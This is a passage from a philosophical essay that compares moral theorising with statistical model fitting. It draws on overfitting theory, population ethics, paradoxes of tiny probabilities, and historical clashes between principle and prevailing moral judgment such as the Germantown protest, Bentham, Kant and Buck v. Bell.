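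Wilson thinks there is little mystery here. He thinks statisticians were surprised because they measured a model's complexity by counting its parameters or by asking whether it could fit noise. He prefers a "soft bias", which favors simple functions without ruling any out. His example is a polynomial with many powers of x and a penalty that grows with the power, so it uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests on three problems, such a polynomial with powers up to 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial with the same powers, at every sample size.

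A model with more parameters can also be simpler, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest description. Wilson reports that, after training, larger networks can often be compressed into smaller files than smaller ones can.

He relies on a guarantee that statisticians have known for decades. Give every theory h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data, and let the data be n independent cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every theory satisfies

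error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The guarantee doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. A theory with thousands of parts can have a good guarantee, even a better one than a one-parameter theory, if its prior probability isn't too low.

Theories A, B and C had 1, 5 and 13 clauses and conflicted with 10, 3 and 0 of 40 judgments. If each clause again takes 4 bits and δ is 5%, the guarantee is that A will conflict with at most 52% of new judgments, B with at most 53% and C with at most 70%. Tossing a coin would give an expected error rate of 50%, so 40 judgments are too few for the guarantee to be useful. If C matched all of 10,000 independent judgments, its limit would be about 4%, and its 13 clauses would hardly matter.

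Sterkenburg and colleagues think there is still no explanation of why flexible models predict well. Classical theory links good prediction to the simplicity of a whole *class* of models, where a simple class is one that can't fit just any data. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to good prediction. How simple one model is also depends on the language used to describe it, as with Goodman's "grue". Guarantees like Wilson's hold for any prior, including one that favors complicated theories. They are useful only if the theories that fit the data are probable under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem.

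This seems right, and it implies that a long moral theory need not carry a greater risk of overfitting than a short one. Suppose a philosopher decides, before looking at any case judgments, to compare five traditional moral codes with hundreds of rules each. By the classical theory, she runs no greater risk of overfitting than if she compared five one-line principles, because she has only five options either way. The danger comes from the freedom to add and change rules after seeing the judgments. Long theories usually leave more of that freedom, so length is often a good warning sign.

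Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that the way people collect and organize data may produce simple patterns in it. If so, a simple theory might do well on trolley cases partly because philosophers built those cases from a few elements, such as tracks, switches and the number of people at risk.

### A broad rule with many isolated exceptions

Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) that divides an exact fit into a smooth part that does the predicting and a "spiky" part that fits the remaining errors without affecting much else. A moral theory could have the same structure.

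Suppose a broad rule with five clauses is correct. People have judged 4,000 cases, and 200 of their judgments (5%), scattered at random, are wrong. A casebook states the rule and adds 200 exceptions, each covering only one of the misjudged cases, so it matches all 4,000 judgments. On a new case, none of the exceptions applies, so the casebook gives the same verdict as the rule alone.

The casebook does badly on a count of clauses, because it has 205 of them. Picking out one case in 4,000 takes about 12 bits, while removing one conflict saves only about 4, so the rule has a much shorter total description. This correctly favors the rule as the true theory, since the casebook contains 200 falsehoods. But it doesn't follow that the casebook predicts badly, and this weakens the argument that a theory with many exceptions must fail on new cases. How much damage an exception does depends on how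 many other cases it covers. The single clause about the superiority of husbands gives the wrong verdict on millions of marriages.

Dubova and colleagues distinguish theories that are simple because they have few components from theories that are simple because they could accommodate few patterns of data. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. Counting a theory's clauses measures only the first kind of simplicity, and the second matters more for prediction.

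### Why moral theories rarely meet the conditions

The casebook's exceptions are harmless only because each covers a single case, which also makes them hard to accept as moral claims. If it was permissible to break this particular promise, it should be permissible to break any other promise like it in every relevant way. If a defender explains the exception by saying, for example, that the promise was trivial, the exception extends to other trivial promises. If the original judgment was wrong, the theory now gets those cases wrong too. She could keep the exception narrow by appealing to incidental details, such as the date and the color of the promiser's coat, which is roughly how the weak directions absorb noise in linear regression. But then she has to give those details a little moral weight.

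Moral theories written by people are also too small to benefit from the second descent, which begins only after a model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data exactly. Predicting well can take many times more. Clauses aren't numerical parameters, so the comparison is loose, but nobody could write down or follow a moral theory with 100 clauses for every case judgment. A philosopher who adds clauses until the theory fits every judgment is more likely to stop near the point of exact fit, where prediction is worst in double descent. Even the neural network that Agrawal and colleagues trained on the Moral Machine data had far fewer parameters than decisions to fit, so it was nowhere near the second descent.

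In the mathematical examples, the fitting method always selects the smoothest or smallest exact fit. Philosophers have to choose such a fit by judgment, and they may revise a general rule to accommodate an error. If someone changes her account of promises because of one mistaken verdict, the error can affect her verdicts on other promises, rather than being confined to a spike at that one case.

Shared bias is a more serious obstacle, because it affects the broad rule. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, a model that fits the data exactly predicts nearly as well as the best-tuned model, whether or not the best-tuned model can learn the true pattern. "Benign" therefore means only that memorizing the noise adds little error. The slaveholder's judgments about whipping follow a simple pattern based on skin color.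 A learner with a strong simplicity bias would find that pattern quickly and apply it reliably to new cases.

A theory that memorizes mistaken verdicts also still gets those cases wrong. This rarely troubles an engineer, who already has the labels for the training images and cares about new ones. In ethics, the recorded cases may be the ones that matter. A hospital that fits its policy to a mistaken verdict about a type of patient will repeat the mistake when it next treats such a patient. And if the common verdict on Footbridge is wrong, a theory that memorizes it gives the wrong answer to the question philosophers have been asking. Predictions about new cases also suffer when errors are common. Wilson reports that models that fit image data exactly predict steadily worse as researchers alter more of the labels.

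The harm from overfitting also depends on what the model is for. A classifier that memorizes its training images can still classify new ones, but an image generator that memorizes them may just reproduce them. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and cites a 2026 workshop paper by Farghly and colleagues, *Benign overfitting does not occur in diffusion models*.

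Finally, the favorable results assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Belkin and colleagues state this assumption, and Dubova and colleagues regard it as an open question how well such models do in entirely new settings. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a simple solution to a hard problem often relies on a superficial feature, which can pass a held-out test and then fail when circumstances change. For example, if the wrong acts in every recorded trolley case involve pushing somebody, "Don't push people" fits the verdicts as well as "don't kill people as a means", and it is arguably simpler. It would also pass a test on any number of similar trolley cases, but it would not imply that the doctor in Transplant acts wrongly.

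## Applying a fitted theory far outside ordinary experience

A philosopher may fit a moral theory to familiar cases and then apply it to very different ones. Most moral judgments are about a few people and fairly likely outcomes. But some questions involve far larger populations or far smaller probabilities, such as how good it would be if billions more people lived in the distant future, or whether to give up a sure benefit for a one-in-a-trillion chance of an enormous one. Two theories that fit the familiar judgments equally well can give completely different answers to these questions.

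### Two theories that agree about small numbers

Suppose we want to know how good it is for n people to live good lives. On the linear theory, the value is n, so each life adds as much as the one before. On the capped theory, the value is 1000(1 − e^(−n/1000)), so each life adds slightly less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1,000.

| Good lives | Linear theory | Capped theory |
|---|---|---|
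| 10 | 10 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 999.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

At ten lives, the theories differ by half a percent. If a single judgment of value is typically off by 10%, we would have to average about 1,600 independent judgments to reduce the typical error to 0.25%, half the difference between the theories. A 1% bias shared by all the judgments would hide the difference however many we collected.

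Judgments about larger numbers would make it easier to tell the theories apart, but they are much less reliable. Beckstead cites an experiment in which people would pay essentially no more to spare 90,000 people a kidney stone than to spare 9,000 when they considered only one of the two options.

The ceiling of 1,000 is also arbitrary. With a ceiling of 20, ten lives would be worth only 7.9, which many people would reject. With a ceiling of a million, the capped theory matches the linear one even more closely at ten lives. So judgments about small numbers can rule out a low ceiling, but they can't show that there is no ceiling.

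Ordinary curves behave in the same way. Williamson points out that at extreme values of x, a polynomial's value depends almost entirely on its highest-power term. In the earlier example, the polynomial that passes through all five readings predicts about 59 million at x = 100, where the true value is 200. Its highest-power term is in the equation only because each reading was off by one unit.

### Populations of different sizes

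*Population ethics* asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ranking outcomes by total well-being implies the *Repugnant Conclusion*. For any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Suppose ten billion excellent lives are worth 100 each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion lives worth 1 each would have twice that total.

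A ceiling on total value doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the larger total still comes slightly closer to the ceiling. The theory would need a separate, lower ceiling for lives that are barely worth living.

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows why the conclusion is so hard to escape. Beckstead presents it with three populations, to which we can add some numbers:

- A contains ten billion people with lives worth 100 each.
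- A+ contains the same people, just as well off, and a separate group of ten billion with lives worth 50 each, which are still very good.
- B contains all 20 billion people, with lives worth 80 each.

It is hard to believe that adding people with very good lives makes things worse, so A+ seems no worse than A. B seems better than A+ because it contains more well-being and no inequality. But many people think that A is better than B, because they believe quality matters more than quantity once there are enough happy people. These judgments conflict if "better than" is *transitive*, as Huemer's formal principle about three outcomes requires. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment.

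Someone can avoid the contradiction by deciding that B is better than A after all. But then we can repeat the argument starting from B. If each round doubles the population and lowers the value of each life by a fifth, 20 rounds lead to about ten quadrillion people with lives worth little more than 1 each.

Other philosophers deny that A+ is at least as good as A. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems that don't depend on that judgment. One of them assumes that we can get from any level of well-being to any other in a finite number of slight steps. It shows that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five of these conditions, other things being equal:

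- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then it is the better one.
- *General non-extreme priority.* There is some number of people such that giving them all excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for leaving one other person slightly worse off.
- *Non-elitism.* A slight loss to one better-off person is made up for if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
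- *Weak non-sadism.* There is some number of people with bad lives such that adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding them.
- *Weak quality addition.* For any existing population, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of barely good ones.

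Ranking populations by total well-being violates weak quality addition, because enough barely good lives will outweigh any number of terrible ones. Ranking them by average well-being violates weak non-sadism, because adding a huge number of barely good lives to a very happy population can lower the average more than adding a few bad lives would.

No theory can match all the judgments in these paradoxes, however many clauses we add, just as even the most flexible curve can't pass through two different readings at the same x. Beckstead concludes that population ethics should mostly be "damage control", in which philosophers preserve as many of our values as they can and expect to give up some things that seem obvious.

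He also thinks these results should make people fairer to complete theories. Anyone can look up which of Arrhenius's conditions a complete theory violates, while a vague theory may have no known counterexamples only because nobody can tell what it implies.

This is good advice, but the theorems don't show which judgment to give up. Beckstead doesn't find it deeply compelling that A is better than B when A contains ten billion people, though he finds it more plausible when A contains 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is hard to know how much to trust a judgment about so many happy people.

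### Tiny chances of enormous value

Similar trouble arises when probabilities become very small. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and almost certainly dies that night.

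We usually evaluate such offers by *expected value*, which we find by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If we apply the linear theory to years of life, each trade multiplies the expected value by 9.99, so the person should accept them all. On the capped theory, the expected value is 996 after the fourth trade, which offers 10,000 years, and 995 after the fifth, which offers 100,000. The person should therefore stop after four trades, even if the devil offered 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years for the fifth.

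Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unwelcome features:

- *Recklessness.* For any sure payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some finite payoff so large that a chance of it at that probability is better.
- *Timidity.* At some point, no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability. This is true however strictly we define "slight".
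- *Non-transitivity.* The theory's ranking of prospects isn't always transitive.

The proof uses the devil's method, starting from a sure payoff. If a theory isn't timid, we can always improve a prospect by lowering its probability slightly and raising the payoff enough. Repeating this finitely many times makes the probability as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless.

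Recklessness has consequences beyond the devil's offers. In the St. Petersburg game, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units of value, where n is the number of flips. The expected value is 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, which is infinite. A version that always pays an extra 1,000 units is plainly better, but it has the same infinite expected value. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a reckless theory will rank even the smallest chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one.

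### A defense of fanaticism

*Fanaticism* is nearly the same claim as recklessness, and few philosophers defend it. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, imagines someone with $2,000 to give to charity. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson also finds it counterintuitive to choose the research, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

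A person might find it easier to refuse one trade in a series like the devil's than to accept the result, so Wilkinson asks how a theory that rejects fanaticism treats gambles of different sizes. On the capped theory, a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain, by 1.8 to 1.0. But saving 10,000 for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving 20,000, by 1,000 to 900. The second choice multiplies every payoff in the first by 10,000, and Wilkinson thinks that shouldn't change which option is better.

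A theory can avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, as the naturalist Buffon proposed in the eighteenth century. But if we ignore every chance below one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of saving one person counts as better than a very slightly smaller chance of saving everyone on Earth.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism can make present choices depend on the distant past. Suppose that the total value of all n lives ever lived is 1000n/(n + 1000), another capped formula, which gives 9.9 for ten lives. We can add 1,000 lives for certain, or take a 60% chance of adding 4,000. If nobody else had ever lived, the sure option would be better, with an expected value of 500 against 480. If 10,000 people had lived in ancient Egypt, the gamble would be better, with 924 against 917. It seems absurd that we would need to study Egyptology to decide. He defends an argument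 of this kind against recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

This example doesn't count against the exponential formula in the table, because past lives shrink all its differences in the same proportion. But if we extend the formula to outcomes that are bad overall by making n negative, the value falls faster and faster, reaching about −22 million at n = −10,000. Even a tiny risk of a bad enough outcome would then outweigh any sure benefit. Beckstead and Thomas find this recklessness about bad outcomes roughly as counterintuitive as recklessness about good ones.

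The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to fanaticism because people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win such unlikely bets. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so even fanatical choices will eventually succeed if enough people make them. This reply seems weak when the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. If ten billion people each took such a gamble every second for a billion years, the chance that even one would succeed would be about 3 in 10⁷⁴. The reply needs something like an infinite universe with infinitely many people making decisions, which Wilkinson thinks is plausible.

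### What to do when the judgments are unreliable

Trusting the simplest theory that fits familiar cases means accepting its verdicts in all the extreme ones, even when they are counterintuitive. One reason to do so is that people are bad at judging very large and very small numbers. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. According to Beckstead, people will pay about the same to insure against a risk of one in 100,000 as against a risk a hundred times smaller. People who barely distinguish between these chances probably can't tell when a gamble on an even smaller chance is worth taking.

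If we discard judgments about very large numbers of lives, we remove the evidence against the linear theory without adding any for it. Judgments about ten lives fit the capped theory just as well, so the choice between the two depends entirely on the prior. A straight line is also the simplest account of how far a spring stretches under light weights, but it is wrong for weights heavy enough to deform the spring.

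*Against being fanatical*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends keeping a simple rule and adding exceptions for cases where it seems crazy. For example, we could maximize expected value except in *Pascal's mugging*, where someone promises an astronomical reward, such as creating 10⁵⁰ happy lives, in return for something trivial. The essay argues that nobody gives simplicity unlimited weight, since almost nobody accepts a theory with only one or two axioms if it fits far fewer judgments. A few strong judgments about important cases can therefore justify an exception. The essay compares this approach to threshold deontology, the view that we should follow moral rules unless the consequences become bad enough.

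If one of the devil's offers doesn't look like a mugging, neither does the next. Wherever the exception begins, a tenth of a percent of probability suddenly matters more than any number of years, so the amended theory is timid at that point. The essay replies that nobody knows where that point is, and that stating the weights explicitly might help to find it. One reader complained that without a formula or worked examples it was hard to see what the proposal meant in practice. The exception also looks like overfitting, because it bends the theory to fit our least reliable judgments.

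A third response is to use different theories in different ranges. Beckstead suggests taking the reckless and timid approaches wherever each seems plausible. He would continue to give enormous weight to the far future but generally ignore infinite payoffs and extremely far-fetched ones. He doesn't claim that this is ultimately correct, only that it is the best we can do until someone resolves the paradox.

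Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, defends a similar view. He points out that physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet reasonably use each where it works. He thinks we can likewise ignore formal decision theory when probabilities fall below some vague threshold, which he refuses to specify exactly.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Chappell objects that the trilemma isn't only about formal theories, because anyone who is disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel answers that we needn't decide in advance what we would do. A real offer of this kind would upset so many of his beliefs about the world that he can't predict his reaction, and he isn't sure that someone who lived for 10⁵⁰⁰ years would still be him.

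That seems a fair answer about the devil, but people already have to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of human extinction. Beckstead's conclusion about the far future depends on which side of the boundary those risks fall on. Ethics has no equivalent of the experiments physicists can use to find out where a theory stops working.

Finally, we could divide our confidence among several theories and maximize expected value across them. Suppose we give 99% to the capped theory and 1% to the linear one, and measure both in units of one good life. A million lives are then worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990, and more than 90% of this comes from the theory we think is almost certainly false. The combined value has no ceiling, so we would accept all of the devil's trades. Beckstead and Thomas show more generally that, under approaches to moral uncertainty that rely on expected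 utility theory, anyone who gives recklessness any credence must be reckless. We could avoid this by acting only on the theory we find most probable, but then the other theories would have no influence on what we do, even if we thought them nearly as likely.

### Whether moral words have a settled meaning at the extremes

So far we have assumed that there is a right answer about a million lives, even if nobody knows it. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to doubt this. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. So we can call people "strong" without saying which kind of strength we mean, until we compare two of the strongest people in the world.

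A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't settle whether the word refers to how people rate their lives or how much positive emotion they feel. Scandinavians come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives, while Latin Americans come first when researchers ask about positive emotion. Two people who learned the word from the same cases might agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

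Alexander thinks we learned our moral words like this too. He compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Someone who learned morality from such cases may have learned to do whatever all of these views recommend, which gives no guidance when they disagree. In everyday life, for example, we rarely need to decide whether higher total or higher average well-being makes an outcome "better", because making some people better off without harming anyone raises both. We do need to decide in Parfit's paradox, where the two conflict.

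Alexander says this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. A realist can reply that "better" refers to something whose nature we may not fully understand, as "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry. But samples of water had a common structure for chemists to discover. The realist needs some reason to think that the familiar examples of good outcomes also share a structure, and that it is, say, total rather than average well-being.

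Even if Alexander is right, people can't always avoid the extremes. Governments already adopt policies that affect how many people will live in later centuries. If the ordinary meaning of "better" doesn't settle which future is better, policymakers have to decide what they care about, like the person in Carlsmith's example who reconsiders pigs after being horrified by a dog's suffering.

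## Past conflicts between principle and prevailing moral judgment

People have often used a principle to challenge the common judgment of their day, on subjects such as slavery and marriage, and later generations have formed a view about who was right. These disputes provide a rough test of when to side with a principle. Nobody can check what a simple theory implies about 10⁸⁰ happy people in this way.

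### Principles that later generations accepted

In April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, protested against slavery in a letter to their local meeting. John-Charles Duffy's edition of the *Germantown Protest* (2021) calls it the first antislavery document written in the colonies that became the United States. Other Quakers owned Africans, and most colonists accepted this. The four relied on the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are". They reminded their readers that travelers at sea feared being captured by Turkish ships and sold into slavery. They also argued that anyone who condemns theft must not buy stolen goods, so colonists could not excuse themselves by saying they had only bought slaves and never captured any. Finally, they appealed to self-interest, warning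 that slavery gave the colony a bad name in Europe and put off settlers.

The local meeting passed the protest to a higher one, which called it "a thing of too great a weight" to decide, according to the minutes in ExplorePAHistory's *Germantown Friend's Protest Against Slavery*. The highest body, the Yearly Meeting, declined to comment. Milestone Documents' *A Minute against Slavery, Addressed to Germantown Monthly Meeting* attributes this to the Quakers' commercial and personal ties with slaveholders. Philadelphia's Yearly Meeting forbade its members to own slaves in 1776, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865.

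Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote *Offences Against One's Self* (published in 1978) in about 1785, when England punished sex between men with hanging. He held that the law should punish an act only to prevent a greater harm, and he found no such harm when both partners were willing. Montesquieu had claimed that the practice weakened men, but Bentham pointed out that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers. Voltaire had claimed that it would end the human race if everyone took it up. Bentham replied that this was truer of celibacy, so by that reasoning monks would deserve a worse punishment.

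Bentham found sex between men disgusting, and suspected that disgust was the real reason for the law against it. He argued that lawmakers who cared about harm would punish the most obviously harmful acts first, yet England made sex between men a capital crime while punishing maiming with only prison and a fine. A theorist needs this kind of independent evidence to explain a judgment away. Bentham granted that other people's disgust was painful to them and so counted as a harm. But he thought it rested on prejudice, which argument might reduce, and that if hatred justified punishment, Protestants could not condemn the Portuguese for burning Jews.

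Bentham suppressed the essay for fear of public outrage, according to Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. The blog Jesus in Love (2014) reports that a fragment appeared in 1931, long before the whole essay did. In 1967 Parliament legalized sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales. Later generations have accepted only part of Bentham's case, because many of his ancient examples involve sex between men and boys, which people now condemn as abuse.

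Bentham applied the same principle to animals in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), when the law treated them as mere property. In a footnote he argued that what matters is whether a creature can suffer, not whether it can reason or talk. He still thought it acceptable to eat animals, because a quick death at human hands was usually less painful than a natural one. Parliament banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. Most people now agree that animal suffering matters, but they disagree about how much.

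John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that the law should treat women as men's equals. Most people thought women's subordination was natural. Mill replied that nobody could know what women were naturally like while men controlled their education and livelihoods, and that there was no need to forbid women to do things they were incapable of doing. He also complained that people who hold an opinion because of a strong feeling often become surer of it when they lose an argument, since they conclude that the feeling has a deeper basis the argument didn't reach. In 1867 the House of Commons had rejected, by 196 votes to 73, his proposal to give women the vote. British women won the vote on the same terms as men in 1928.

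### Principles that later generations rejected

When Kant wrote about lying to a murderer who asks where his victim is, the example was already very old. Jens Timmermann's *Introduction* (2025) to his book on the subject finds it in Augustine, and reports that most Enlightenment thinkers allowed the lie. Samuel Johnson, for instance, thought truthfulness was the general rule, but that a prior duty not to betray a man to his murderer justified an exception.

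In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant proposed a clause to explain why we may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. He argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant rejected the clause in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797) because he thought exceptions destroy the universality that makes something a principle. He argued that every lie wrongs humanity in general by weakening the trust on which contracts depend, and that a liar is responsible for whatever follows from the lie. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out, and your friend has in fact slipped out without your knowledge. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thought you could justly be blamed for his death, but not if you had told the truth.

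Kant's essay has convinced very few people. In *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, Timmermann (2025) calls the argument about contracts "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by Johann David Michaelis. Kant had not previously published an absolute ban on lying, and in his lectures of the 1770s he had allowed untruths in some extreme cases. Many Kantians now say that the ban doesn't follow from his principles.

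In the other case, the US Supreme Court applied a principle from a dispute about smallpox vaccination to forced sterilization. The Court had upheld compulsory vaccination in 1905. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), it upheld Virginia's order to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had committed to an institution as "feeble minded". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the public welfare may require the best citizens to give their lives, so it may also require smaller sacrifices from people who "sap the strength of the State". He wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes".

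In Buck v. Bell, Holmes was hardly defying his contemporaries. Virginia's legislature had passed the law, and only one of the nine justices, Pierce Butler, dissented, without giving reasons. But the decision overrode a judgment that most people would have insisted on in their own case, that the state may not operate on people to stop them having children.

Both steps in Holmes's argument have critics. EPPC's *Judicial Precedents and Vaccine Mandates*, which opposes such mandates, points out that the man in the vaccination case faced only a fine. *Buck v. Bell: Due Process of Law?* objects that a state's right to demand its citizens' lives doesn't imply a right to demand anything less, because some evils are worse than death. Holmes's facts were doubtful too. He counted Buck's baby daughter as a third generation of "imbeciles", but the legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that she had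 made her school's honor roll.

According to Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had programs that sterilized almost 70,000 people in total. North Carolina's lasted until 1977. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck v. Bell*, though Karst (1986), in an encyclopedia entry, called its authority doubtful.

### When sympathy corrects a principle

Feelings can also correct a bad principle when argument does not. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty, because the only morality he knows treats slaves as property. He believes he is robbing Jim's owner, who never harmed him. He sets off to turn Jim in, but feels sick when Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck tells a lie much like the one Kant forbade telling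 a murderer who is looking for your friend.

Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that all the reasons in this episode favor turning Jim in. Huck has only sympathy to set against them, and afterward he thinks he acted wrongly out of weakness. This is a problem for anyone who treats case judgments as the data of ethics. Huck judged that he should give Jim up, and this agreed perfectly with his principles, so a method that considered only his judgments and principles would have given him no reason to revise either.

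Bennett compares Huck with two real people. The Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler urged his officers to carry out mass murder without losing their human feelings. He suffered nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor blamed on inner conflict, but he followed his principles anyway. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no such conflict. He started from the principle that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, which seems reasonable for ordinary crimes, and argued that because a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, eternal torment is just.

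Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win. A mother may have to hand a terrified child to a doctor, and he thinks a soldier fighting the Nazis would have been right not to let the horrors of war turn him into a pacifist. Principles also help people behave well when they are tired, angry or depressed. He advises people to keep checking their principles against their sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when he saw men die in the First World War and stopped believing that it was sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

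Philosophers disagree about how much credit Huck deserves. James Montmarquet denied that Huck's action was praiseworthy, because Huck didn't believe that he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects that view. Others think that Huck's concern for Jim was a moral insight that he couldn't put into words. On that reading, he judged the case correctly but trusted his judgment less than the principles he had learned.

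### From past errors to present ones

Beckstead recommends trusting moral intuitions less, partly because of past moral errors. People were confidently wrong about how to treat women, children, slaves, gay people, foreigners and animals, and these errors were shared biases rather than noise. He argues by induction that we probably make similar errors, even where we feel sure. He also cites experimental evidence of bias and the paradoxes of population ethics.

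Beckstead offers three replies to the objection that past moral errors came from ignorance and that we know much more now. First, psychologists have found that people often reach a verdict by instinct and look for reasons afterward, so they can find a new excuse when the facts refute an old one. Second, it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to have nearly all the relevant facts. Third, available facts don't always change minds. Americans typically believe that about 20% of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, but the true figure is below 1%.

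He doesn't think philosophers are exempt either. Aristotle defended slavery, Heidegger was a Nazi, and Kant had terrible opinions about women and about children born outside marriage. Mill did much better, so error wasn't inevitable, but the general record isn't reassuring.

The induction seems sound, but it doesn't favor principles over case judgments. Many of the errors on Beckstead's list were backed by a theory. Aristotle had an account of why some people were slaves by nature, and Huck's conscience relied on a respectable principle against theft. Beckstead himself distrusts both kinds of judgment, so the history of error is a reason for less confidence in both. To show that principles deserve more trust than case judgments, we would need evidence that principles were usually right when the two conflicted.

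### What a tally of past conflicts can show

The principle prevailed in four of the six historical disputes described here, counting Bentham's on animals as a win. This is very weak evidence that principles are reliable, because people remember some disputes and forget others. Suppose reformers have set a principle against common judgment 1,000 times and were right 100 times. If we remember 40% of the reformers who were right and 2% of those who were wrong, the famous cases will consist of 40 successes and 18 failures. Principles will seem to be right 69% of the time, although they were right 10% of the time.

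We also decide who was right by our present moral judgments, whose reliability is part of what we want to test. Bennett admits that when he calls a morality bad, he can't prove that his own is better. In 1927, many educated Americans would have seen compulsory sterilization as a victory of reason over sentiment.

This worry has a partial answer. The Quakers who shelved the Germantown protest had not consulted any slaves, and no woman sat in the House of Commons that voted down Mill's proposal. If a shared bias came from people judging their own privileges, it should shrink when the people who lacked those privileges get a say. This is a good reason to trust present judgments about slavery and women's rights more than those of 1688 or 1867. It doesn't apply to judgments about animals or future generations, who still have no say.

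It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed to the changes that followed. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its Caribbean colonies became less valuable. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher replied that the slave economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the trade in 1807. Others emphasize religious revival, the revolts of enslaved people, or sympathy. Lynn Hunt, for example, has argued that reading novels taught eighteenth-century Europeans to feel for people unlike themselves. The Germantown protest probably had little effect, since few people seem to have known about it until its rediscovery in 1844. Bentham's essay could not have persuaded many members of Parliament in 1967, though similar ideas about harm and the limits of law may have reached them through Mill.

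Whether today's agreement with a past argument is evidence that it was right depends on why people changed their minds. If the argument itself persuaded them, their agreement is not independent evidence for it, just as a utilitarian's trained intuitions are not independent evidence for utilitarianism. If economic interest changed their minds, their agreement is independent of the argument but may have nothing to do with the truth. The strongest evidence comes from people who reached the same verdict in unrelated ways. In the case of slavery, the Germantown Quakers started from the golden rule, Bentham started from suffering, and the people who rebelled against their masters knew slavery from experience.

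### Whom the exception protects

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but each dispute was about whether a principle should have a certain exception. The exceptions differ in an interesting way.

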